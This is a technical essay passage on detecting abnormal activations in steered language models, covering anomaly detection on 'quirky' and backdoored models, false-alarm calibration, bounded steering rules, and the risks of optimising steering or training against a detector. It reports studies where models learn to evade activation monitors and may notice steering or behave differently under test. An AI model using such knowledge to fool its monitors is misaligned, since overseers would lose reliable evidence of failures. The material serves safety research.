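To pass the audit, the steering vector had to beat all three kinds of control, both on average and on the questions where it did worst. It did not beat the flipped pairs on average, and it beat none of the controls on its worst questions. On seven of the 128 questions, it moved the model at least 1.5 logits the wrong way. Vectors that steered towards French passed a similar audit in both Qwen and DeepSeek, so the standard is achievable.

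Failing an audit may also mean that the test was too weak to find a real effect. *SteerCheck* recommends planting effects of known size to learn what the test can find. The hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted could serve this purpose for a detector.

### Looking for a changed mode of reasoning in "quirky" models

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag cases where a model reaches its answer in an abnormal way, even if the answer looks normal. An informal research note from the AI alignment organisation ARC, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. The model might predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. A detector would have to tell these two cases apart even though the predicted pictures are the same.

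In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on models with a known abnormal mode. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another, such as Bob. The labels record how the model was supposed to reason rather than whether its answer was wrong, because the faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer.

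The normal examples used to train the detectors came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter and twelve new names of each kind, so even its normal cases differed somewhat from the training examples. The table shows AUROCs averaged over many detectors, most of which used activations.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
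| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two sets of names on the hemisphere, inference and science questions, so there was little abnormal behaviour to detect. It had learned to do so on populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did no better than chance on average. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, an earlier report from the same project, called the Llama results "discouraging" and said the group was giving this work a lower priority.

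Some of the successes are also doubtful. In the first version of the task, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Using more names made detection harder for most kinds of question. On modular addition, Mistral behaved almost the same for both sets of names, yet the average AUROC was 0.88, so the detectors may have been distinguishing the prompts rather than the reasoning.

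The easy and hard questions also differed in ordinary ways that could affect the detectors. In the population task, EleutherAI found that activations on hard questions separated from those on easy ones even when the model answered normally, perhaps because the hard questions were about smaller cities. In the science task, the answer was "true" for nearly all the easy questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones, which may explain the detectors' poor results. But the population task had a similar reversal, and the detectors for Mistral did well on it.

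A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise false alarms because of such a shift. Suppose easy normal questions score 1 to 2, hard normal questions 5 to 6, and hard abnormal questions 8 to 9. The AUROC on the hard questions is 1, but a threshold of 2, set on the easy ones, would flag every hard question. Johnston and colleagues report only AUROCs, so even the arithmetic results don't establish a usable false positive rate.

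Other scores computed from the same activations added little. Across tasks and layers, the performance of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of at least 0.97 with that of a neighbour-based score and of a score based on sparse-autoencoder features. Other detectors estimated how much replacing each attention head's output would change the answer. On Mistral's inference questions, one of these had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these mechanistic methods did consistently better than detectors that used activations alone.

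Detectors that used the whole batch of unlabelled test questions did better. One averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance. An operator could use this approach to review stored answers, but not to stop the first bad answer, because it needs a batch of questions.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reported AUROCs of at least 0.98 on backdoored language models, which are trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The method tests how well trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input, rather than measuring distances between activations. A deliberately trained backdoor may leave a clearer trace than a steering failure, so the method would need its own test on steered models.

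### From single tokens to whole answers

A detector usually scores one token at a time, but an operator has to accept or reject a whole answer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of acceptable tokens and rejects an answer if it flags any token. For an answer of 500 tokens with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

so it would reject about 99% of acceptable answers. To reject only 1% of them, the false positive rate per token would have to be

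1 − 0.99^(1/500) ≈ 0.00002

or 0.002%, which is one token in 50,000. Among 100,000 stored natural activations, only about two would score above that threshold, so the researcher would be setting it from two examples.

False alarms on neighbouring tokens are correlated because the tokens share context. With a false positive rate of 1% per token, if false alarms always came in runs of ten, a 500-token answer would have only 50 independent chances of a false alarm, and the detector would reject about 40% of acceptable answers. If every token in an answer raised an alarm together or not at all, it would reject only 1%. Calculating the false positive rate per answer therefore requires both the per-token rate and how the errors cluster.

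Calibrating on whole answers is simpler. The operator computes the highest token score in each of many acceptable answers and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those maxima. The sample size is then the number of answers, so a hundred answers of 500 tokens each provide 100 tests of the rule, although they contain 50,000 activations. With no false alarms in 300 independent answers, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%.

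The threshold also depends on text length, because the maximum is more likely to be high in a longer text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their long prompts contained computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Attacks missed in long prompts |
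|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest values | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Averages all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Takes the highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The probes also differ in other ways, so how they combine tokens may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern makes sense, because a maximum can react to one odd token among a million, while an average dilutes a short attack until it can't be detected. Averaging over short windows avoids both problems.

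Averaging scores over a window of tokens could also help detect steering, since an operator often adds the same vector at every token of an answer. If steering shifts the score by one standard deviation at each token, and the natural variation is independent between tokens, the average over 25 tokens shifts by five of its own standard deviations. Correlation between tokens would reduce this gain. Averaging only makes the steering easier to detect, so the operator would still have to check that the averaged score predicts bad answers.

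### How many alarms are correct

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose an operator generates 10,000 steered answers and 1% of them are bad. If the detector catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 90 bad answers and 495 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
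| Acceptable answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms (about 15%) are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it still catches 90% of failures, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.9%.

If half the answers in a test set are bad, the same detector looks much better, with about 95% of its alarms correct. Researchers often build such balanced sets because they provide more failures to study. An operator should recalculate the share of correct alarms using the failure rate expected at the chosen steering strength.

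### Calibrating by layer, position and domain

A score of 100 may be ordinary at one layer and extreme at another. It can also vary with position, as with the Qwen model whose generated tokens had much shorter activations than its prompt tokens. One solution is to compare each score only with reference scores from the same layer, a similar position and the same kind of text:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

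where n is the number of reference scores. A low p means an unusually high score for that group. With 200 references, the lowest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so a threshold of 0.002% would need at least 50,000 of them.

With a single threshold for all text, the overall false positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of text. Suppose 90% of an operator's traffic is ordinary prose and 10% is legal documents. If the false positive rate is 0.2% on prose and 8.2% on legal documents, the overall rate is the 1% the operator intended, but lawyers get about 40 times as many false alarms per document as everyone else.

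*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* shows that calibrating a detector with few examples can be hard. It used 200 normal runs to set a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean inputs, but the threshold flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of them in the backdoor tests and 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests. Calibration on general instructions also did not transfer to questions about emails or code.

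The paper attributes the excess to random variation in a small sample. But random variation should sometimes make the rate too low, and the average was too high in all four models. The researchers apparently included each example in its own reference data when they estimated the normal mean and spread within each layer, though not when they estimated how the layers vary together. This makes the example's score too low, as it does with nearest-neighbour scores, and may explain part of the excess.

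The best single layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 45, depending on the model and the backdoor. An operator who picks a layer by trying many must therefore measure the false positive rate again on fresh data. Dividing the reference data by layer, position and domain leaves fewer examples in each group, so a division is worth adding only where the scores clearly differ.

### When reference data go out of date

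Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the same text can produce different activations afterwards. A detector that still uses the old reference data may flag normal behaviour or miss a harmful change.

EleutherAI encountered this kind of problem when it tested a normalizing flow, trained on the original Llama model, on fine-tuned quirky models. The flow's probability density was a poor score, with an average AUROC of 0.58. The researchers then kept the flow but recalculated the mean and covariance of its outputs from trusted runs of the fine-tuned models. The resulting Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as for raw activations. On addition questions, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.99.

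Either the fine-tuning or the unusual format of the prompts may have shifted the activations. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but an operator would have to recalibrate the detector in either case. This is easier if the operator has kept the reference texts as well as their activations, because the updated model can process the same texts again. A new system prompt or number format could also change the activations, so the check is worth repeating after those changes too.

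Collecting new references from live use is riskier because the detector will learn to treat any bad steered answers in the collection as normal. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data to reduce later false alarms, but someone first has to confirm that they are harmless.

### Missed failures and needless alarms

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If π is the share of bad answers, the expected cost per answer is

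π · (share of bad answers missed) · C_miss + (1 − π) · (false positive rate) · C_alarm

where C_miss is the cost of missing a bad answer and C_alarm the cost of a needless alarm. In the example of 10,000 answers, the detector prevents 90 failures at the price of 495 needless alarms. It is better than having no detector only if a missed failure costs more than 5.5 times as much as a needless alarm.

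Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by weighting three error rates: 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the false positive rate on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. The much larger weight on ordinary prompts partly reflects how rare attacks are. If 1% of prompts were attacks, the first two weights would make one missed attack count about ten times as much as one false alarm on an ordinary prompt.

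For the cooking company, a false alarm might mean only a short delay while the model answers again without steering. But removing the refusal vector also removes its intended protection, so requests that might be dangerous would need a different fallback. If the detector missed a bland or repetitive recipe, it would do little harm, but if it missed dangerous advice on home canning, someone could become ill. The company may therefore want different thresholds for different requests.

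A second, more resource-intensive check can reduce the harm from false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues sent a Gemini model the 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain, the error was lower than for either method alone, although the uncertainty was wide. A steering detector could similarly send suspicious answers to a human reviewer or compare them with unsteered ones. But the second check covers only the answers that the first one flags, so the first threshold has to be low enough to catch the serious failures.

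False positives can also distort a safety evaluation. Suppose steering makes a model misbehave in 20 of 100 test runs, and a detector wrongly flags half of those 20 and none of the others. If the evaluators discard the flagged runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 20% to about 11%. They should therefore report results both with and without the flagged runs.

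## What happens when steering or training is optimised against the score

An operator can use a score for unusual activations to set the steering strength before an edit, as well as to check the edit afterwards. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that operators still mostly choose the strength by ad hoc tuning, although no single strength suits every request. But if the score was used to choose an edit, passing is weaker evidence that the edit kept the activations natural. The evidence weakens further when someone searches for edits that pass or trains a model against the detector.

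### The largest strength that stays inside a boundary

*In-Distribution Steering* computes a separate steering strength for each layer and token. The researchers first sort prompts by whether the unsteered model shows the target behaviour on them, and record the activation at each prompt's last token. The steering vector is the usual difference of means. They keep only the principal components that explain 40% of the variance and measure Mahalanobis distance from the group that shows the behaviour. The boundary ε is the 95th percentile of that group's distances.

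The rule uses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within the boundary. To find it, rescale the kept components so that the group has a variance of 1 in every direction, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. If u is the activation's position relative to the group mean in these coordinates, and w is the steering vector, the condition is

‖u + αw‖² ≤ ε²

Multiplying out gives

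aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, with a = ‖w‖², b = 2u·w and c = ‖u‖² − ε²

The largest strength that satisfies this is the larger root of the quadratic:

α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

Suppose there are two kept components, with u = (−3, 1.5), w = (1, 0) and ε = 2.5. Then a = 1, b = −6 and c = 5, so the roots are 1 and 5. The activation enters the region at strength 1 and leaves it at strength 5. The rule sets the strength to 5, which moves the activation across the region to (2, 1.5), on the far edge.

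If the activation starts at (−3, 3) instead, no strength brings it inside, and the quadratic has no real root. The rule still steers, using α = −b/2a, which is 3 here and leaves the activation at a distance of 3.

The researchers tested the method on six chat models. The table shows averages across three open-ended tasks, in which they steered the models towards making things up, seeking short-term rewards and complying with harmful requests. "Gain" is the net increase in answers that show the behaviour, as a share of the answers that lacked it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and a lower value usually means more fluent text.

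| Model | Gain: adaptive | Gain: fixed strength of 1 | Perplexity: adaptive | Perplexity: fixed strength of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 5.96 | 5.54 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 3.63 | 2.96 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4.88 | 4.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.29 | 5.73 | 5.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.26 | 3.69 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.33 | 4.60 | 4.13 |

The adaptive method produced more of the behaviour in every model, with a small increase in perplexity. Some of the gain may come from steering harder. In Gemma 2 2B, its average strength over layers and tokens was between 0.12 and 0.33, compared with 0.08 for the fixed method. The comparison included only fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5, so it doesn't show how the adaptive method compares with a fixed strength tuned for each model. On harmful requests alone, a fixed strength of 1 produced a slightly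 larger gain in three of the six models and lower perplexity in all six.

Another adaptive method, which has no such boundary, often produced incoherent text. On harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B, its output had a perplexity of 27.5, compared with 5.4 for *In-Distribution Steering*. This suggests that the boundary helps, although the researchers calibrated the other method on spam text messages, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

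Staying within the boundary did not always preserve accuracy. When Qwen2.5 7B was steered towards correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the adaptive method roughly halved the share of correct answers, while a fixed steering strength of 1 slightly raised it.

The boundary also leaves the components that hold the other 60% of the variance unconstrained, so the vector can push the activation any distance along them. The reference activations come from the last token of a prompt, but the rule also applies to generated tokens, whose activations can differ. The 95th percentile cutoff is also a convention. In Gemma 2 2B, a looser boundary produced slightly more of the target behaviour, and the researchers did not report where fluency began to suffer.

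### Keeping the activation's length

Other methods keep the activation's length constant and change only its direction. *Angular Steering* (2025) does this by rotating the activation within a plane that contains the steering direction, leaving the components outside that plane unchanged.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, argue that the usual shortcut for this rotation distorts the activation's length, and they replace it with a true rotation. But the shortcut, as they write it, also preserves the length, because it replaces the part of the activation in the plane with a vector of the same length at a fixed angle. The shortcut sends every activation to the same angle, while the true rotation turns each one by the same amount from where it started. For example, if the part in the plane is (3, 4) and the angle is 90°, the shortcut gives (0, 5) and the true rotation gives (−4, 3),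 both of length 5.

In eight models, Dang and Ngo's method kept perplexity below their warning level at every angle, while the shortcut often pushed it above that level, especially in small models. Both methods preserve length, so something else must explain the improvement. It may be Dang and Ngo's choice of layers, as they steer only at layers where the two groups of example prompts have means on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction.

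*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* isolates the effect of length by comparing edits that end in the same direction. Suppose an activation is perpendicular to the steering vector, and the target cosine similarity between them is 0.7. Adding the vector leaves the original content intact but makes the activation about 1.4 times as long (1/√(1 − 0.7²)). Rotating it keeps the length the same but shrinks the original content to about 71% of its size.

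Across seven models, strong rotation damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text much more than addition did. Making the rotated activation 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the steering effect. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a 20% increase is at least 2.5 times the natural standard deviation reported earlier, so a norm score would probably flag it. An operator who minimised the norm score would therefore choose the edit that harms the model more.

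### Which changes count as costly

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fix both the activation's length and its final alignment with the steering vector. Many activations meet these two conditions, and the method looks for the one, x, that minimises

(x − h)ᵀM(x − h)

where h is the original activation and M is the average of hhᵀ over natural activations. This makes changes expensive along the directions that natural activations use most, on the theory that many features depend on them.

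Mahalanobis distance does nearly the opposite, because it uses the inverse of the covariance. Suppose natural activations have a mean of zero and variances of 100 and 1 along two directions. Moving an activation by 1 from the mean along the first direction adds 100 to the penalty under Nguyen and colleagues' rule but only 0.01 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Moving it by 1 along the second direction adds 1 to both. Their rule therefore gives the smallest penalty to the shifts to which a Mahalanobis detector is most sensitive.

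In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between this cost and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the comparison mixes steering strengths, and stronger steering raises the cost and lowers accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that the cost helps predict accuracy once the strength is known. In four models, average accuracy with the method differed by less than 0.4 points from average accuracy with simple rotation.

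### Limiting the step or the output

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, limit the size of the step instead. They steer models that take images as well as text, using a refusal vector computed from text alone. They first find the average activation for prompts the model refuses and for prompts it accepts. If an activation already leans towards refusal, they move it along the refusal vector by

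r = min(‖h − μ_refuse‖, ‖h − μ_accept‖)

which is the distance to the nearer average. They call the sphere of this radius a trust region, reasoning that a step within it stays in territory that the examples cover.

That reasoning is doubtful for unusual inputs. The step follows the refusal vector, which may not point towards either average, and the step gets longer the further the activation is from both. An activation 30 units from the nearer average moves by 30, so the limit allows the largest edits to activations that are already furthest from the examples.

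In practice the method often worked well. In Qwen3-VL, the refusal rate rose from 14% to 79% for unsafe images, but only from 0.1% to 2.2% for safe ones. Accuracy on a broad test of questions about images hardly changed in four of the five models, but fell from 50.8% to 38.2% in the fifth, Qwen3.5. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this drop to excessive refusals.

The gate in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* scores how unusual each activation is before any edit. It weakens steering as the score rises past a chosen percentile, and switches steering off if the score exceeds every score in the reference set. This avoids pushing an already unusual activation further. But if the cooking company's gate switched off the refusal vector for unfamiliar inputs, a dangerous request in an unusual form would get the least protection.

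*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a rule that edits only activations outside a typical range. It uses a direction v, of length one, that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant persona, and sets a minimum τ at about the 25th percentile of natural values along it. The edit can be written as

h′ = h + max(0, τ − v·h)·v

The rule leaves activations above the minimum unchanged. It keeps one coordinate in its usual range, but that coordinate may still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the activation.

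An operator can also limit how much steering changes the output. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries several strengths and keeps the largest one for which the next-token probabilities stay within a set KL divergence of the unsteered ones. This rule permits a large shift along a direction that has no effect on later layers. However, the divergence also rises when steering does what the operator wants. Turning a helpful answer into a refusal requires a large change in the probability of the first word, so a tight limit could block it.

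### Why the same score can no longer vouch for the result

When *In-Distribution Steering* finds a strength that fits, the steered activation ends up exactly on the boundary. Every such activation then has the same score, so the score's AUROC for telling sound answers from nonsense is 0.5. A detector with the same boundary would flag none of them. It would also pass activations steered with a badly made or random vector, because the rule would have scaled those to fit too, so a pass confirms only that the software applied the rule correctly.

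The same reasoning applies to a norm score after a rotation. It also applies in part to diffusion loss after the denoising repair described earlier, because the repair pulls activations towards states that are typical under the same diffusion model.

Limiting the distance from natural activations may still be worthwhile, since it should reduce any damage that distance causes. But the evidence for that has to come from a measure the limit did not control, such as the perplexity figures in the table above or human ratings of the answers.

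Some internal measurements also remain informative. The strength the rule chooses varies from token to token, and for some tokens no strength fits. Either signal might help predict bad answers, though *In-Distribution Steering* does not test this. An operator could also score later layers or the components the rule left out.

Even if each token passed on its own, the pattern of scores across an answer would reveal the steering. Only about 5% of the natural reference activations lie beyond the 95th percentile, whereas the rule puts token after token right at it. This pattern would help someone looking for hidden edits, but it wouldn't show whether the answer is reliable.

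### Searching for an edit that works

The methods so far adjust how a fixed steering vector is applied. A search over directions has much more freedom, and Liu and Chen illustrate the risk with hidden pathways they planted in language models. They used distributed alignment search, which rewards an edit for producing the chosen answer, regardless of the mechanism.

The table shows how many of the successful interventions got more than half their support from planted pathways. The ranges cover the three pathway families that push individual neurons outside their natural range.

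| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, 81% to 100% of successes went through the planted pathways. The share was lower on the agreement task. Liu and Chen say the model's natural signal is strong there, so a shortcut was less necessary for the search.

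The search only partly explains the reliance on these pathways. Liu and Chen also took directions learned on the unmodified models, before any pathways existed, and applied them at 0.2 to 4 times their normal size. On the gender task, 31% to 77% of the successes still depended mainly on the pathways. Strong steering along an ordinary direction can therefore trigger a pathway by accident. This is a concern for any steering vector, although Liu and Chen made these pathways easy to trigger.

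Liu and Chen then added a naturalness penalty to the search in GPT-2:

loss = task loss + 5 × (average distance of later neuron activity from its natural region)

The natural region comes from unedited runs that gave the intended answer. The penalty was also tried on the restricted search described earlier, which excludes the genuine directions.

| Search on the gender task | Success rate: without → with penalty | Successes mainly through pathways: without → with penalty |
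|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 94–98% → 87–89% | 98.5–100% → 4.5–4.7% |
| Genuine directions excluded | 35–66% → 17–41% | 100% → 92–100% |

In the unrestricted search, the penalty shifted nearly all the successes to the model's own mechanism and lowered the success rate by only a few points. In the restricted search, successes became rarer, but almost all the remaining ones still used a planted pathway. Penalising unnatural routes helps only if the search can reach a natural one. An operator who asks for behaviour that the model has no normal way of producing may be in the same situation as the restricted search without knowing it.

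Liu and Chen could distinguish these outcomes because they could switch the pathways off. They could not have done so from the penalty alone, and an ordinary model has no such switch. The experiment covers only one small model and one pair of layers. It provides little evidence about pathways made of normal neurons in abnormal combinations, because on this task the unrestricted search didn't rely on such pathways even without the penalty.

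Trying many settings by hand is also a search. Suppose an operator tests 200 combinations of vector, layer and strength, of which 20 are sound. If a detector passes 90% of the sound combinations and 10% of the unsound ones, 18 of each will pass. A random choice among these 36 has a 50% chance of being sound, up from 10% before the check. But if the operator picks the combination with the strongest effect, and unsound combinations tend to have stronger effects, the chance may be much lower than 50%.

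### Training a model under the detector

Training can change the model itself, including the activations it produces and what its later layers do with them. Suppose a developer rewards a model during training for passing a detector. The case against doing so rests on three premises:

1. The score is an imperfect stand-in for reliability, so some unreliable states pass.
2. Many different states share a score. In 4,096 dimensions, the activations at a Mahalanobis distance of 64 form a surface with 4,095 dimensions, and the score treats every point on it alike.
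3. Training rewards any state that passes, whatever the reason it passes.

If unreliable states that pass the detector are easier to reach than reliable ones, training will tend to produce them. The detector then stops flagging the model's states, but the failures continue. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that a model trained against a detector applied to its activations can learn to evade it.

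Training against a naturalness score doesn't necessarily go wrong. In GPT-2, optimising against such a score mostly led to the normal mechanism when that mechanism was available. But the detector's readings alone can't show whether training has worked. If a detector flags 10% of answers before training and 1% afterwards, the failure rate may have fallen from 10% to 1%, or it may still be 10% while the detector now misses nine failures in ten.

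Some people in AI safety call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues against treating research on the technique as forbidden too. Its author does not know whether using it in frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it could help considerably and that it would be a mistake not to find out. The post also calls the technique a longer-term bet because it is painful to add to current training systems.

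*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with critics of the straightforward version of this training for language models, but defends research into other designs. It gives the example of the human brain, where believing that a distant friend is happy can be rewarding, so the reward seems to depend on what the brain's model of the world contains. The example suggests that such a system can work, but it doesn't explain how to keep the reading of a language model's internal representations accurate as they change during training.

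### Keeping some evidence independent

The simplest reply to the argument is to keep the score out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the distinction with someone looking for a French speaker. If they ask passers-by to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. The test works badly if they advertise a million-pound prize for the translation, because anyone can get it from ChatGPT.

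As with alarms, how much a pass is worth depends on the base rate. If π is the share of good models, and good and bad models pass at rates g and b, the chance that a passing model is good is

πg / (πg + (1 − π)b)

If half the models are good and good models pass ten times as often as bad ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is good from 50% to 91%. If 1% are good and they pass only twice as often as bad ones, a case the post considers, a pass raises the chance from 1% to about 2%.

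The calculation also assumes that the detector has not influenced how developers make the models. If they adjust the training data after each failure until a model passes, they are optimising against the detector by hand, though in far fewer steps than training would take. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals related to alignment, so training and validation are less separate than they seem. It argues that some signals are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for validation, and that the signals developers hold back determine how well they can measure alignment later.

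Holding back a second detector would help if it caught failures that the first missed. Two detectors that each miss 10% of failures would both miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same failures. In the tests on "quirky" models, three different scores computed from the same activations did well on the same tasks and badly on the same tasks, so detectors that share activations may also share failures. A site score and a test that clamps later neurons should differ more, because they measure different things. To check, researchers could train against one detector, then measure how much the bad behaviour declines and how much worse the other detectors become at catching what remains.

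Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that iterating or training against a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is. It mainly argues for relying on what the model does. Behavioural tests don't depend on the activation score, and other people can more easily judge their results.

Evaluations can still miss failures. In an example from *Calibrating alignment evals*, a model passes 97% of an evaluation. That result means little without the evaluation's sensitivity (true positive rate), which is the share of real failures it detects. If there are no false alarms, the true failure rate is 5% at a sensitivity of 60%, but about 3% at a sensitivity of 99%. Sensitivity is hard to estimate when a model behaves differently under test. Steering can suppress the model's recognition of the test, but the steered state may not be natural,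 and some models can notice the steering.

Finding rare failures also requires many tests. If the cooking assistant gives dangerous advice in one answer in 10,000, a test of 300 answers has about a 3% chance of including at least one case. For a 95% chance, the company would need to check about 30,000 answers.
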